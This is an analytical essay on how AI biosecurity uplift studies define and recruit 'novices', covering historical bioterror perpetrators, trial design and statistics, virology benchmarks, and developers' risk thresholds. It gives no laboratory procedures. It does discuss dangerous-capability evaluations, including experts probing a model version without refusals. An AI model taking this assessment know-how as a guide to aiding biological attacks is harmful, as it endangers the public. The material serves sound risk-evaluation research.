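Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the biosecurity community at first divided AI systems into language models, which would "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, and specialised biological models, which would "raise the ceiling" by extending what experts could do. On that view, it made sense to test chatbots on novices. Righetti and his co-authors think coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are changing the risks because these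 agents could help people build or adapt the specialised tools.

The best argument for starting with trained people is that they need less from the model and are better at noticing its mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose a project has ten steps and the model's advice on each step has a 50% chance of being right. A biologist who can already do eight of the steps needs advice on only two, and has a one in four chance of getting good advice on both. A novice needs advice on all ten, can't tell when it is wrong, and has about a one in a thousand chance of getting good advice on every step.

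The table applies these assumptions to Righetti's counts of 20 million STEM graduates, who stand in for the novices, and 150,000 people with doctorates in wet-lab biology.

| How often the model is right | Novices with good advice throughout | Biologists with good advice throughout | Number of novices | Number of biologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 20,000 | 37,500 |
| 80% | 11% | 64% | 2.1 million | 96,000 |
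| 95% | 60% | 90% | 12 million | 135,000 |

These numbers are not forecasts, because they leave out manual skill, money, the police and how few people want to make an attempt. But they suggest that both sides could be right, at different times. With the weakest model, more biologists than novices get the help they need, and a study of novices would find almost nothing. With a model that is right 80% of the time, more than twenty novices get that help for every biologist who does. If each biologist is ten times as likely as a STEM graduate to make an attempt, as Righetti assumes, biologists account for more of the danger until the model is right about 72% of the time.

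If models improve in roughly this way, novice uplift is a late warning. A developer that waited for novices to succeed before adding safeguards could release several models that were already useful to trained people. The danger during that period would be smaller than it later became, but a study of novices would not detect it.

How much this matters depends on what developers do in the meantime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. These companies did not wait for a novice to succeed, so an earlier warning would have changed less for them. It would matter more to a developer that had not yet added safeguards, and most to one about to publish a model's weights. In the METR essay, Righetti notes that his plan for twice-yearly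 trials assumes a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do for weights it has already published.

### Two replies in favour of novices

One reply is that novices matter more because they far outnumber experts. The example above supports this for good models but not for poor ones. The reply also depends on how much more likely a trained person is to try than a novice, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

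Forecasters seem to regard novice studies as informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which is a large change in risk to draw from one study. The estimated risk still rose by much less than fivefold, perhaps because the forecasters thought that much of it came from trained people or from accidents, which novice uplift would hardly affect.

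The other reply is that studies of expert uplift will be substantially harder to run, as Righetti admits in the METR essay, though he wants researchers to start piloting them now. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices. Success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and the work would need closer oversight because the results themselves could be dangerous.

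Experts are also harder to compare with one another. Someone three years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory are both experts, but if one worked with AI and the other without it, a researcher would learn very little about AI by comparing their results. Random assignment reliably evens out such differences only in a large study.

A crossover design would reduce this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Half the experts would do one task with the internet and then a different task of similar difficulty with AI, while the other half would use AI first. Practice and tiredness would then affect both conditions about equally. Amazon's crossover group did not balance the order this way, because everyone in it worked without the model first and then went back to the same plan with it.

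Recruiting individual experts is possible. OpenAI found 50 biologists with doctorates for its 2024 trial, and Gupta and colleagues list a trial by Anthropic in which 30 experts got no significant uplift from Claude 3. Amazon recruited 12 biology specialists to mark the plans. Each had to have a relevant doctorate, be well advanced in one, or have expertise in the weapons themselves.

Amazon did not test biology graduates, master's students, new doctoral students or laboratory technicians, a large group with more training than the participants and less than these markers. The rival view is about people like them, whose training has gaps. They are also much easier to find than virologists, and a researcher could recruit a fairly uniform group by taking, for example, only first-year doctoral students in molecular biology. The difficulty of studying leading experts is therefore a poor reason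 for excluding everyone with more training than an unfinished degree.

### Who has attempted biological attacks

The few past cases provide some evidence about who attempts biological attacks and who succeeds. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. Only one of the terrorist incidents killed anyone: the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a senior government biodefence researcher had sent them, but he died before he could stand trial.

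Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, looked at attackers' training in more detail. His 2001 revision covers the twentieth century and includes 180 confirmed cases involving people or groups not working for a state, many of whom only made threats. Carus counted training in medicine, microbiology or pharmaceutics as expertise.

| Perpetrators' training | Terrorist cases | Criminal cases | Other or uncertain | Total |
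|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific or medical | 4 | 17 | 2 | 23 |
| None known | 6 | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| Not enough information | 17 | 15 | 89 | 121 |

Of the 121 cases in the last row, 91 were threats of a single kind. Almost all of these threats were hoaxes, and Carus thinks people without technical expertise probably made them.

Untrained people do try, but Carus found that they rarely got far. There is evidence that they obtained a biological agent in only six of the 36 cases, and they used it in only one, a prisoner's murder of a guard. In 16 of the 23 cases with trained perpetrators, at least one was a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. One of these perpetrators, a Japanese physician and bacteriologist, infected at least 66 people before his arrest in 1966.

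Physicians and microbiologists are well under 1% of the population but were involved in about 9% of all confirmed cases. This supports part of the rival view and fits Righetti's assumption that a biologist is more likely than other people to make an attempt. Amazon's ceiling would exclude all of these physicians and microbiologists.

But most of the trained perpetrators were criminals, a term Carus uses only for people with personal or financial motives. Some wanted to kill one particular person. Only four of the 23 cases with trained perpetrators were terrorism, compared with six of the 36 cases without known training. Four cases are too few to show what training a terrorist is likely to have.

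In past cases, people without training have also relied on someone who had it. Carus found that small groups generally had one member with scientific or technical skills, whom the others directed or supported. In two murders, in 1910 and 1933, the person who wanted the victim dead lacked the skills and found a physician willing to help. IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026) reports that investigators in India have charged a doctor and two other men, though the allegations are unproven.

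These partnerships are the best historical argument for studying novices. A person with a motive but no skills has had to find an accomplice, who might refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. A good enough AI model could replace the accomplice. If that is the danger, studies should test people who would have needed an accomplice, and they may well be laypeople below Amazon's floor.

The Rajneeshee cult's 1984 attack in Oregon involved a different kind of partnership. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) calls it one of the largest incidents of bioterrorism in American history. According to Carus, a nurse created the cult's biological programme and relied on a trained laboratory technician for the bench work. Neither fits the usual picture of an expert or a novice. The technician probably had more professional experience than Amazon's ceiling allows,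 and might also have exceeded Active Site's limit on laboratory practice.

Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, studied 426 named people with links to chemical or biological plots. They could establish the education of only 74. Of those 74, 73% had at least some higher education and 45% had at least begun a postgraduate degree. Gary Ackerman also worked on the Amazon study, whose upper limit for novices would exclude anyone in the 45% who had studied biology.

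The figures don't show how many that would be, because they don't give people's subjects and they combine chemical with biological plots. Reporters and courts may also be more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one, which would make the 74 look better educated than the rest. Only a fifth of the 426 helped produce a weapon, so many of the educated people may have been leaders or organisers who never needed technical skill.

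Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel compared people in the same database with violent extremists in the United States. According to Maryland Today, a university news site, they found no evidence that education affected whether an extremist pursued chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with Carus's findings, because Guarrieri and Meisel studied who tries, while the clearest pattern in Carus's cases is in who obtains an agent and uses it. Together, the two studies suggest that a lack of training has done more to make people fail than to stop them from trying.

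A lack of skill may also have kept some people from trying. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) concludes that terrorists since 11 September 2001 have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found that lone actors and small independent cells largely fit their ambitions to their abilities. If so, some untrained people never attempted a biological attack because they knew they would fail, and no database includes them. A better model could make these people more likely to try as well as more likely to succeed, so the number of untrained people who have tried may be a poor guide to how many would try with its help.

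## How far study groups match the thresholds, and what the mismatch does to the results

Amazon wrote its eligibility criteria to match its own threshold. Other researchers have recruited people who only partly fit the developers' descriptions of a novice. Six imaginary people illustrate how far the definitions overlap.

### Six people and five definitions

- The film graduate has studied no science since school.
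- The computer science graduate writes Python for a living and also gave up biology at school.
- The first-year biology student has passed one university course in cell biology.
- The final-year biology student is a month from graduating but has chosen only lecture and computer courses, and has no laboratory practice.
- The laboratory technician left school at eighteen and has spent five years growing cells for a company.
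- The physicist has a doctorate, has taken no biology since school and has never worked in a biology laboratory.

Suppose also that the two biology students and the physicist can write simple Python, and that nobody took a college-level biology class while at school. The table shows whether each person fits the wording of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds and the criteria of three studies. For Scale AI and SecureBio, "yes" means the person would have qualified for at least one of their two groups.

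| Person | OpenAI | Anthropic | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio | Amazon (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film graduate | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computer science graduate | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-year biology student | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final-year biology student, no laboratory practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technician without a degree | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
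| Physicist with a doctorate | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the final-year biology student counts as a novice under every definition. A study of such students would bear on both companies' thresholds, but it would describe some of the most knowledgeable people within them. The thresholds no longer agree once the student graduates, because a new graduate fits Anthropic's "undergraduate STEM degrees" exactly but is above Amazon's ceiling.

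The technician is the clearest example of the mismatch. Five years of growing cells is surely a relevant background under OpenAI's definition. But Active Site would exclude the technician for having too much laboratory practice. Amazon would exclude them for never having taken a college-level course, and the five years might also put them above its ceiling. The Scale AI and SecureBio study might have accepted them, depending on whether routine cell work counts as "complex biological experiments", but it involved no laboratory work. So there is no laboratory evidence about the person who would probably do best at this kind of work.

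The physicist's doctorate makes the thresholds hard to apply but doesn't affect eligibility for any of the three studies. Amazon excludes the physicist only because they haven't taken a life science course. It is also unclear how the thresholds apply to the first-year student, because one course met the wording of OpenAI's 2023 draft but may not amount to the "background" that both companies now require.

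A study's participants can match a threshold better or worse than its eligibility criteria suggest. In Active Site's breakdown by field of study, half the participants came from biological fields, and they roughly fit OpenAI's definition. The third from other sciences and engineering are unclear cases, and the other 18% probably fall outside it. How many match Anthropic's threshold depends on whether an unfinished degree counts. About four-fifths fit if it does, but otherwise only the 22 whom Hong and colleagues list with a bachelor's or master's degree could fit.

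In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the ten people who answered written questions included a film graduate. Only the two who had studied computing come close to Anthropic's description, though most of the 47 programmers probably fit it. Zhang and colleagues reproduce notes from one question set in which a participant working without AI mentions drawing on "past wet lab work". A definition that allows "little to no experience" doesn't rule this out, but readers who picture ten humanities graduates wouldn't expect it.

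### How the mix of people sets the average

These differences would be harmless if AI helped everyone equally. To see what happens when it doesn't, let *c* be the share of a group that succeeds without AI and *a* the share that succeeds with it. The group's uplift is

*U* = *a* − *c*

If a study contains three groups, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are their shares of the participants, then the study's average uplift is

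*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + *w*₃*U*₃

Researchers set each group's share of the participants when they choose where to advertise and whom to accept, so the average result depends on recruitment as well as on the AI model.

Suppose that one AI tool has the following effects on a single laboratory task. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
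| Laypersons | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4.0 |
| STEM graduates from other subjects | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| Final-year biology students | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 |

It is already hard to say whom the tool helps most, because laypersons have the largest ratio and the smallest difference. Suppose two research teams test this tool on the same task but recruit different mixes of people.

| Study | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
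|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% laypersons, 30% STEM graduates, 50% biology students | 33.4% | 48.1% | 14.7 points | 1.44 |
| B: 70% laypersons, 20% STEM graduates, 10% biology students | 9.4% | 19.1% | 9.7 points | 2.03 |

Study A's mix of subjects is close to Active Site's. Study A could report that AI raised success by about 15 percentage points, and Study B could report that AI doubled it. A reader comparing percentage-point gains would think Study A had tested the better tool, while one comparing ratios would choose Study B. Neither study gives the right figure for a threshold about STEM graduates, whose success rises by 20 points, or to three times the baseline.

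The overall ratio in Study A is low, at 1.44, because biology students make up half of the participants and account for nine-tenths of the successes without AI (30 of the 33.4 percentage points). This keeps the overall ratio near the biology students' ratio of 1.25, and a fourfold gain among laypersons hardly changes it.

A change in the mix can also change a company's decision. Gupta and colleagues count a rise as material only if it covers at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points for success rates. Study A meets that threshold and Study B falls just short. In 2025 Anthropic treated uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable, although it applied this limit to scores for written plans. Both invented studies look acceptable by that standard, even though two of the three groups in them exceed the limit.

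If studies published each group's results separately, a developer could apply its own weights, for example by ignoring the biology students if its threshold is about other graduates. This works only if each group is large enough. In a trial of 153 people, a group making up 18% has about 28 people, or 14 with AI and 14 without. At the invented success rates for laypersons, one would expect about one success with AI and none without, which is too few to show whether AI helped. Researchers who want to know about laypersons therefore need to recruit many of them.

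The formula also assumes that the groups with and without AI have the same mix of backgrounds. Random assignment makes this roughly true, but chance can leave differences. In the Active Site trial, 15 of the 77 people with AI had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with seven of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues describe the groups as well balanced and found no significant difference in education. But if graduates were 20 percentage points more likely than other people to succeed at some task unaided, the imbalance would add about two points to the AI group's lead that were not due to AI. That is small compared with the 14-point lead in growing cells, but larger than the gap between the groups on the core sequence.

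### Very low and very high baselines

A high success rate without AI leaves little room for uplift. AI might still save people a great deal of time, but a count of passes and failures wouldn't measure that.

The warm-up task in the Active Site trial, pipetting accurately, is a mild example. The two groups' success rates were four percentage points apart. But half of the AI group passed within about two days, compared with about three days for the control group, and the median number of attempts was five with AI and eight without. The difference in timing was significant in one statistical test but not in another. So AI may have helped people learn the technique faster, with little effect on the final success rates because most people passed eventually.

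One problem with a very low baseline is that a project may need several things at once, and AI may supply only some of them. A layperson who gets good advice on nine of ten steps still fails, and is scored the same as someone who never started. Yet the AI has brought that person closer to success, which could matter a great deal when the next model supplies the tenth step.

Intermediate results can reveal some of this. Before the trial, Active Site set a milestone for each task as well as a standard for full success. In the RNA measurement task, 18% of the AI group reached the milestone, compared with 9% of the control group, a wider gap than for full success. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the milestone gives a better idea of how AI might have helped people who didn't finish.

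The second problem is that when few people succeed without AI, a trial needs many more participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. If AI raises the rate from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 86 people with AI and 86 without it to have a 90% chance of detecting the change, using the kind of test Active Site based its plans on. If AI raises the rate from 2% to 4%, they need more than 1,200 in each group. A trial with 76 people in each group would probably detect the first increase but almost certainly miss the second.

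Laypersons are particularly hard to study because they have the lowest baseline, so a trial of ordinary size will usually find no significant uplift among them whether or not there is any. Researchers can choose an easier task, but then their results apply directly to that task, and they have to argue that it resembles the harder one.

### Whether background changes the effect

The examples above use invented figures because there is very little evidence about how uplift differs between real groups. The best public evidence comes from the Active Site trial, where all participants had the same tasks and everyone in the AI group had the same models.

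Hong and colleagues looked for moderation, which means that a trait changes how much AI helps. A trait can make people more likely to succeed without doing this. For example, people with higher scores on the test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully (P = 0.003), but AI seemed to help them about as much as it helped people with lower scores (P = 0.90 for moderation).

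Active Site's participants scored well above the general population's average. If the relationship between scores and success held for people with average scores, fewer than 40% would have grown cells without AI, instead of 55%. This estimate extrapolates beyond most of the trial's participants, but it suggests that volunteers' general ability could affect a baseline as much as their degrees do.

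Tests of whether uplift varied with prior experience gave P = 0.27 for biology experience and P = 0.12 for experience with AI. Neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the results are too imprecise to show that background makes no difference to uplift.

Hong and colleagues estimate that each additional standard deviation of biology experience, or between four and five points on their 30-point scale, multiplied the odds ratio for AI by 0.68. This implies that among people with no experience, about 50% would grow cells successfully without AI and about 73% with it, an uplift of about 23 percentage points. Among people with about nine points of experience, the rates would be about 60% and 64%, an uplift of four or five percentage points.

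That would be a very large difference, but the trial can't show whether it is real. The 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.34, which would mean AI made the more experienced people less likely to succeed, to 1.36, which would mean it helped them more than it helped beginners.

Comparing two uplifts takes many more people than measuring one. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves, each half has a margin of error about 1.4 times as wide as the whole trial's. The difference between the halves combines both errors, so its margin is about twice as wide as the whole trial's. For growing cells, the overall margin was about 15 points either way, so the margin for a comparison would be about 30. If AI had added nothing for the more experienced half and 25 points for the less experienced half, researchers running a trial of this size would still have found no significant difference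 more than half the time.

The analysis also covered only one task, growing cells, which Hong and colleagues chose because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Background may matter least for this task, because participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models, whereas assembling DNA required them to judge whether a plan made sense.

The analysis also did not test the traits that the thresholds mention. "Prior biology experience" was a score for practice in five laboratory techniques, so the final-year student with no laboratory practice and the film graduate would both score zero. Hong and colleagues report no test of whether AI helped people with science degrees more than people without them, or biologists more than engineers. They also had no data on people like the technician.

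Finally, the same odds ratio can produce very different uplifts in percentage points. If AI doubles everyone's odds of success, a 2% chance of success rises to 3.9%, a gain of about two points, while a 50% chance rises to 67%, a gain of 17. A test could therefore correctly find no moderation of the odds ratio even though one group's uplift in percentage points was more than eight times the other's.

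### What planners and forecasters expected

When researchers have no data on a group, they have to ask experts how that group would perform. The Active Site trial offers an unusually good check on such judgements because both its planners and a separate set of forecasters recorded numerical estimates.

The planners assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. The figures came from pilot simulations of the three tasks, which assumed that people who did well at growing cells would also tend to do well at producing the virus.

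| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners predicted almost exactly how many people would grow cells without AI. Hong and colleagues write that success at this task was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with their own planning figure of 53%. The planners greatly overestimated how well novices would do at the other two tasks, despite consulting experts and running pilot tests. They also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA and least with growing cells, but the largest gain was in growing cells and there was no gain in assembling DNA.

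Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the trial was still running, to collect predictions from subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). These forecasters expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence.

Only five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, so the true rate for novices like these could be anywhere from about 3% to about 15%. The forecast of 12% is within that range, but the planners' 18.8% is not. Both predictions for the AI group were far too high. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which implies a true rate of no more than about 13%, less than half of what the forecasters expected. The larger mistake was therefore about how much AI would help novices, since both planners and forecasters expected it to more than double the success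 rate.

Hong and colleagues note that this fits a wider finding that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. This was also only one trial, and newer models might have brought the results closer to the predictions. Still, the forecasters were predicting how one group would do on specified tasks in a specified laboratory. Anyone judging how a different group would have done has even less evidence.

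After the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. The data may have settled some disagreements, but people also tend to move towards a group's view once they know it. The narrower range therefore doesn't show how much the trial itself persuaded them.

The results also suggest that the novices differed considerably from one another. In the control group of 76 people, 14 assembled the DNA correctly and nine produced the virus. Five did both, whereas only one or two would be expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. Some of this overlap comes from the people who dropped out, who failed at everything after they left. The rest presumably reflects differences in ability, persistence or useful knowledge, which the two-week limit on laboratory practice would not have evened out.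 An average for "novices" may therefore be a poor guide to the most capable few, whom a developer has most reason to worry about.

### Skill with AI as a hidden trait

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions skill with AI when describing the people in its threshold. Yet this skill could affect uplift more directly than a degree does. It mainly raises success with AI, so nearly all of its effect counts as uplift, while biology training tends to raise success without AI as well.

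To continue the invented example, STEM graduates had a success rate of 10% without AI and 30% with it, an average uplift of 20 points. Suppose that two-thirds of them are casual users of AI, who reach 20% with it, and one-third are skilled users, who reach 50%. The uplift is then 10 points for casual users and 40 for skilled ones. If practice raised the skilled share to two-thirds, the average uplift would rise to 30 points, even with the same model and no change in anyone's education.

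Random assignment makes the comparison fair by giving both groups about the same number of skilled users, but it does not solve this problem, because the result is still an estimate for people with that much skill. Gupta and colleagues also tried to give each group the same proportion of people at every level of experience with language models. They do not report whether the experienced users gained more, which their survey data might have allowed them to check.

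The evidence from the Active Site trial is weak and points in an unexpected direction. On the best estimates, people who reported less experience with AI than average gained about 26 points in growing cells, while people who reported more gained almost nothing. Chance could easily explain this difference (P = 0.12). The measure of experience was also rough, because participants rated themselves. Someone who has used a chatbot every day to write emails may rate themselves as experienced and still not know how to question it about a failed experiment. The baseline surveys also came at the fifth session, when the AI group had already been using the models in the laboratory.

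How much people use the AI is no better as a measure of their skill. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but someone might send many prompts because they are diligent or because they are stuck.

The study by Scale AI and SecureBio gives a better idea of how much skill might add, because Zhang and colleagues also tested models on their own. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model working alone scored 60.5%, while people with AI scored 42.2%. Participants would have done much better on average by copying that model's answers, but they couldn't know in advance which model was best. On the questions about human pathogens, they scored about the same as the average model. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions, they scored 27.8%, higher than even the best model's 21.1%.

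What counts as skill also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better on the written questions, which makes sense when the model's answers are usually better than the user's. In the Active Site trial, the same habit would have led people to order the wrong pieces of DNA. A good user needs to know when to trust the model, which requires either some knowledge of the subject or experience of where the model tends to fail.

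This makes skill with AI hard to separate from education. The computer science graduate probably uses AI tools every day, while the technician may never have needed one at work. If a study found that the graduate gained more, the cause could be the degree, the practice with AI or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by recruiting experienced and inexperienced AI users within each educational group, or by giving half of each group several weeks of training before the trial. Active Site provided four hours of training, which is much less practice than a determined attacker could get.

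## How findings about one group come to be cited as findings about another

People can report a study's numbers correctly but still attribute its findings to a different group of novices by changing how they describe the participants. A journalist may replace the study's definition with an everyday phrase, or a reader may assume that two papers mean the same thing by "novice".

### How the description changes

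In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its next models to reach the High threshold in biology, which concerns help for novices. By the following morning, news reports had extended the warning from people with some training to people with none. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, based partly on interviews with OpenAI executives, explained "novice uplift" as help for people without a background in biology. In Fortune's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, which drew on the Axios interviews, Nolan (2025) went further and wrote of people with "no scientific background".

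| Text | People whom AI could help | Are laypersons included? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | No |
| OpenAI's announcement, footnote | "novice actors with basic relevant training" | No |
| OpenAI's announcement, main text | "people with minimal expertise" | Probably |
| Axios | "those without a background in biology" | Yes |
| Fortune | "individuals with no scientific background" | Yes |

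OpenAI was partly responsible for this, because it mentioned the need for training only in a footnote and used the looser phrase in the main text. Its executives may also have spoken more loosely in the interviews than the policy is written. Nolan's wording also varies. Elsewhere in the article she refers to people with "limited scientific knowledge", which is closer to what OpenAI meant.

The difference is still large. Righetti counts about 20 million STEM graduates and about 200 million people without such degrees. A model that can help someone with a little biology may well be able to help a layperson too, but OpenAI's threshold does not include that claim.

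A label that fits most participants can also be applied to all of them. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post about the two largest recent studies, describes Active Site as "enrolling 153 undergrads". Hong and colleagues report that 81% were undergraduates, and 22 of the other participants had a bachelor's or master's degree. The mistake makes little difference to interpreting the trial's average. It matters more when applying the trial to Anthropic's threshold, because only those 22 could have had the finished STEM degree that Anthropic gives as its example. A reader of the blog post would wrongly conclude that the trial had no graduates, when it had some but too few to analyse separately.

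Even within one paper, "novice" can refer to different groups of people. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that novices were much more accurate with AI than without it, and that novices with AI beat experts on three of four sets of questions. The overall accuracy figure covers the whole study, which had 57 participants, most of them with science or engineering backgrounds. The comparison with experts depends on the ten people who answered written questions. A reader who knows the total could easily think that all 57 were compared with experts.

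*From Protocol to Pipette* repeats both results in a single sentence about "LLM-assisted novices". It then compares them with Active Site's results and concludes that AI is removing the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That may be right, but the studies differed in their participants as well as their tasks. Half of the ten had degrees in the arts or media, while most of Active Site's participants were studying science or engineering.

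In other cases, nobody tested the group that the finding names. The "uplifted novice" in Anthropic's 2025 question test was Claude answering alone. A statement that uplifted novices outscored experts on 17 of the 33 questions would be correct in Anthropic's terms, but almost every reader would think the novices were people.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known comparison between AI and biologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Its figures compare models with experts, but they often come up in discussions of novices.

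The experts were virologists, and they averaged 22.2% on questions within their own specialties. They had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each, without help from AI or colleagues.

That seems very low for specialists, but the scoring is strict. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose that a question has five statements and that a virologist judges each of them correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist gets all five right with a probability of

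0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

which is about the experts' average. On the same assumptions, the 27.7% that novices scored with AI would require 77% accuracy on each statement, and the 5.1% they scored without it would require 55%, only slightly better than tossing a coin. This is a rough calculation, because the number of statements varies and someone who misunderstands the experiment will probably misjudge several of them. But it suggests that the novices' lead over the experts was small, while their gain from using AI was large.

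People usually quote the finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the virologists. That figure is the share of virologists who scored lower than the model, not the share of questions it answered correctly. When experts average 22%, a model can beat nearly all of them and still get most answers wrong. SecureBio later picked out 15 questions that o3 usually failed but that at least one human expert had each time answered correctly, and a newer OpenAI model failed those as well.

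The ranking is evidence that o3 knew more than most virologists about the problems in the test. Concluding that it could help novices also requires assuming that a novice could draw out the same knowledge and use it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes sample text in which an imaginary developer makes this argument explicitly. The developer is worried about people with no more than an undergraduate STEM degree, and assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for them. It would therefore be concerned if a model gave PhD-level advice on technique "in an accessible manner", so it tests the model on virology troubleshooting. But such a test measures the quality of the advice, not how accessible it is.

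Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are better than novices at questioning a model and judging its answers, and that this may partly explain the gap between benchmark scores and their own results. They note that people often use the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench to predict how useful a model will be to novices, although experts wrote the questions. They think the difference in ability could also explain why other researchers have found AI very helpful to trained scientists.

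The ten novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study took the test themselves and did slightly better than the virologists, but Zhang and colleagues gave them the experts' questions. Each question already described the problem in the right terms and listed the possible answers, so a participant could paste it into a chatbot. In a laboratory, a novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, and describe them. The study shows that people without biology training can get good answers to questions an expert has written, but not whether they could have written those questions themselves.

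The Active Site trial is a more direct check on how well the benchmark predicts novice success. Active Site chose its AI models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the AI group had some of the best-scoring models available. That group completed the core sequence no more often than the control group. One trial of mid-2025 models can't show that the benchmark will always mislead, especially since Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle badly written questions much better. If that continues, how well novices word their questions will matter less, and benchmark scores should become a better guide to what novices can get from a model.

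### OpenAI's decisions about the High threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is about people with a basic relevant background, but much of the company's published evidence comes from people with doctorates. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software, as High in this area. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists seven biology and chemistry evaluations.

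| Evaluation | People involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | None for comparison; a model graded the answers | Above 20% in every category |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | An "average human baseline" | Every model beat the baseline of 40% |
| 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of wet-lab experience | Every model scored below their median of 42% |
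| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts with doctorates | Every model beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Design of new threats | Specialists from Signature Science, a research company | No conversation rated Critical |
| SecureBio's assessment | SecureBio staff, including two virologists | Similar to o3, but better where searching the literature helped |
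| "Expert deep dives" | Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity | Near expert level on questions, weaker on practical computer tasks |

None of these evaluations had novices use the model. The seven experts came closest to addressing the threshold, because OpenAI asked them how much the model would help users at various levels. Each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would especially help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement.

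The experts were less worried about inexperienced users, giving the example of an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, who fits OpenAI's definition of a novice fairly well. Such a person would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a "semi-experienced" person by months. The experts did see a real threat from a resourceful, persistent novice, but the card has stronger evidence of a threat from users with more training than the threshold describes.

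OpenAI acknowledged this gap, writing that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It took a precautionary approach because earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, each new one was slightly better, and enough small improvements would eventually take a model over the threshold. This trend is a sensible reason for caution, but most of the scores in it compare models with scientists, and the card gives no estimate of what score would mean that a model could help someone with basic training.

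OpenAI used almost the same words about novices in its GPT-5 system card the following month. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says only that the company is "treating" three new models as High. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models were High for biology and chemistry. Readers can't tell from the rating alone whether OpenAI found that novices could use a model to create a threat or merely could not rule it out. Those who look up "High" in the framework will find the definition about novices and may reasonably assume that OpenAI has evidence from novices.

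OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters for the evaluations used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities. This is better than a single list because evidence that a model helps experts with new work bears mainly on the Critical threshold. The card also covers exploratory tests, three of which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics would support. In another, it developed new methods in computational biology, and in the third it carried out simulated laboratory work. None of the three involved a human user. The first two are better evidence of what a working scientist could get from the model than of what a novice could.

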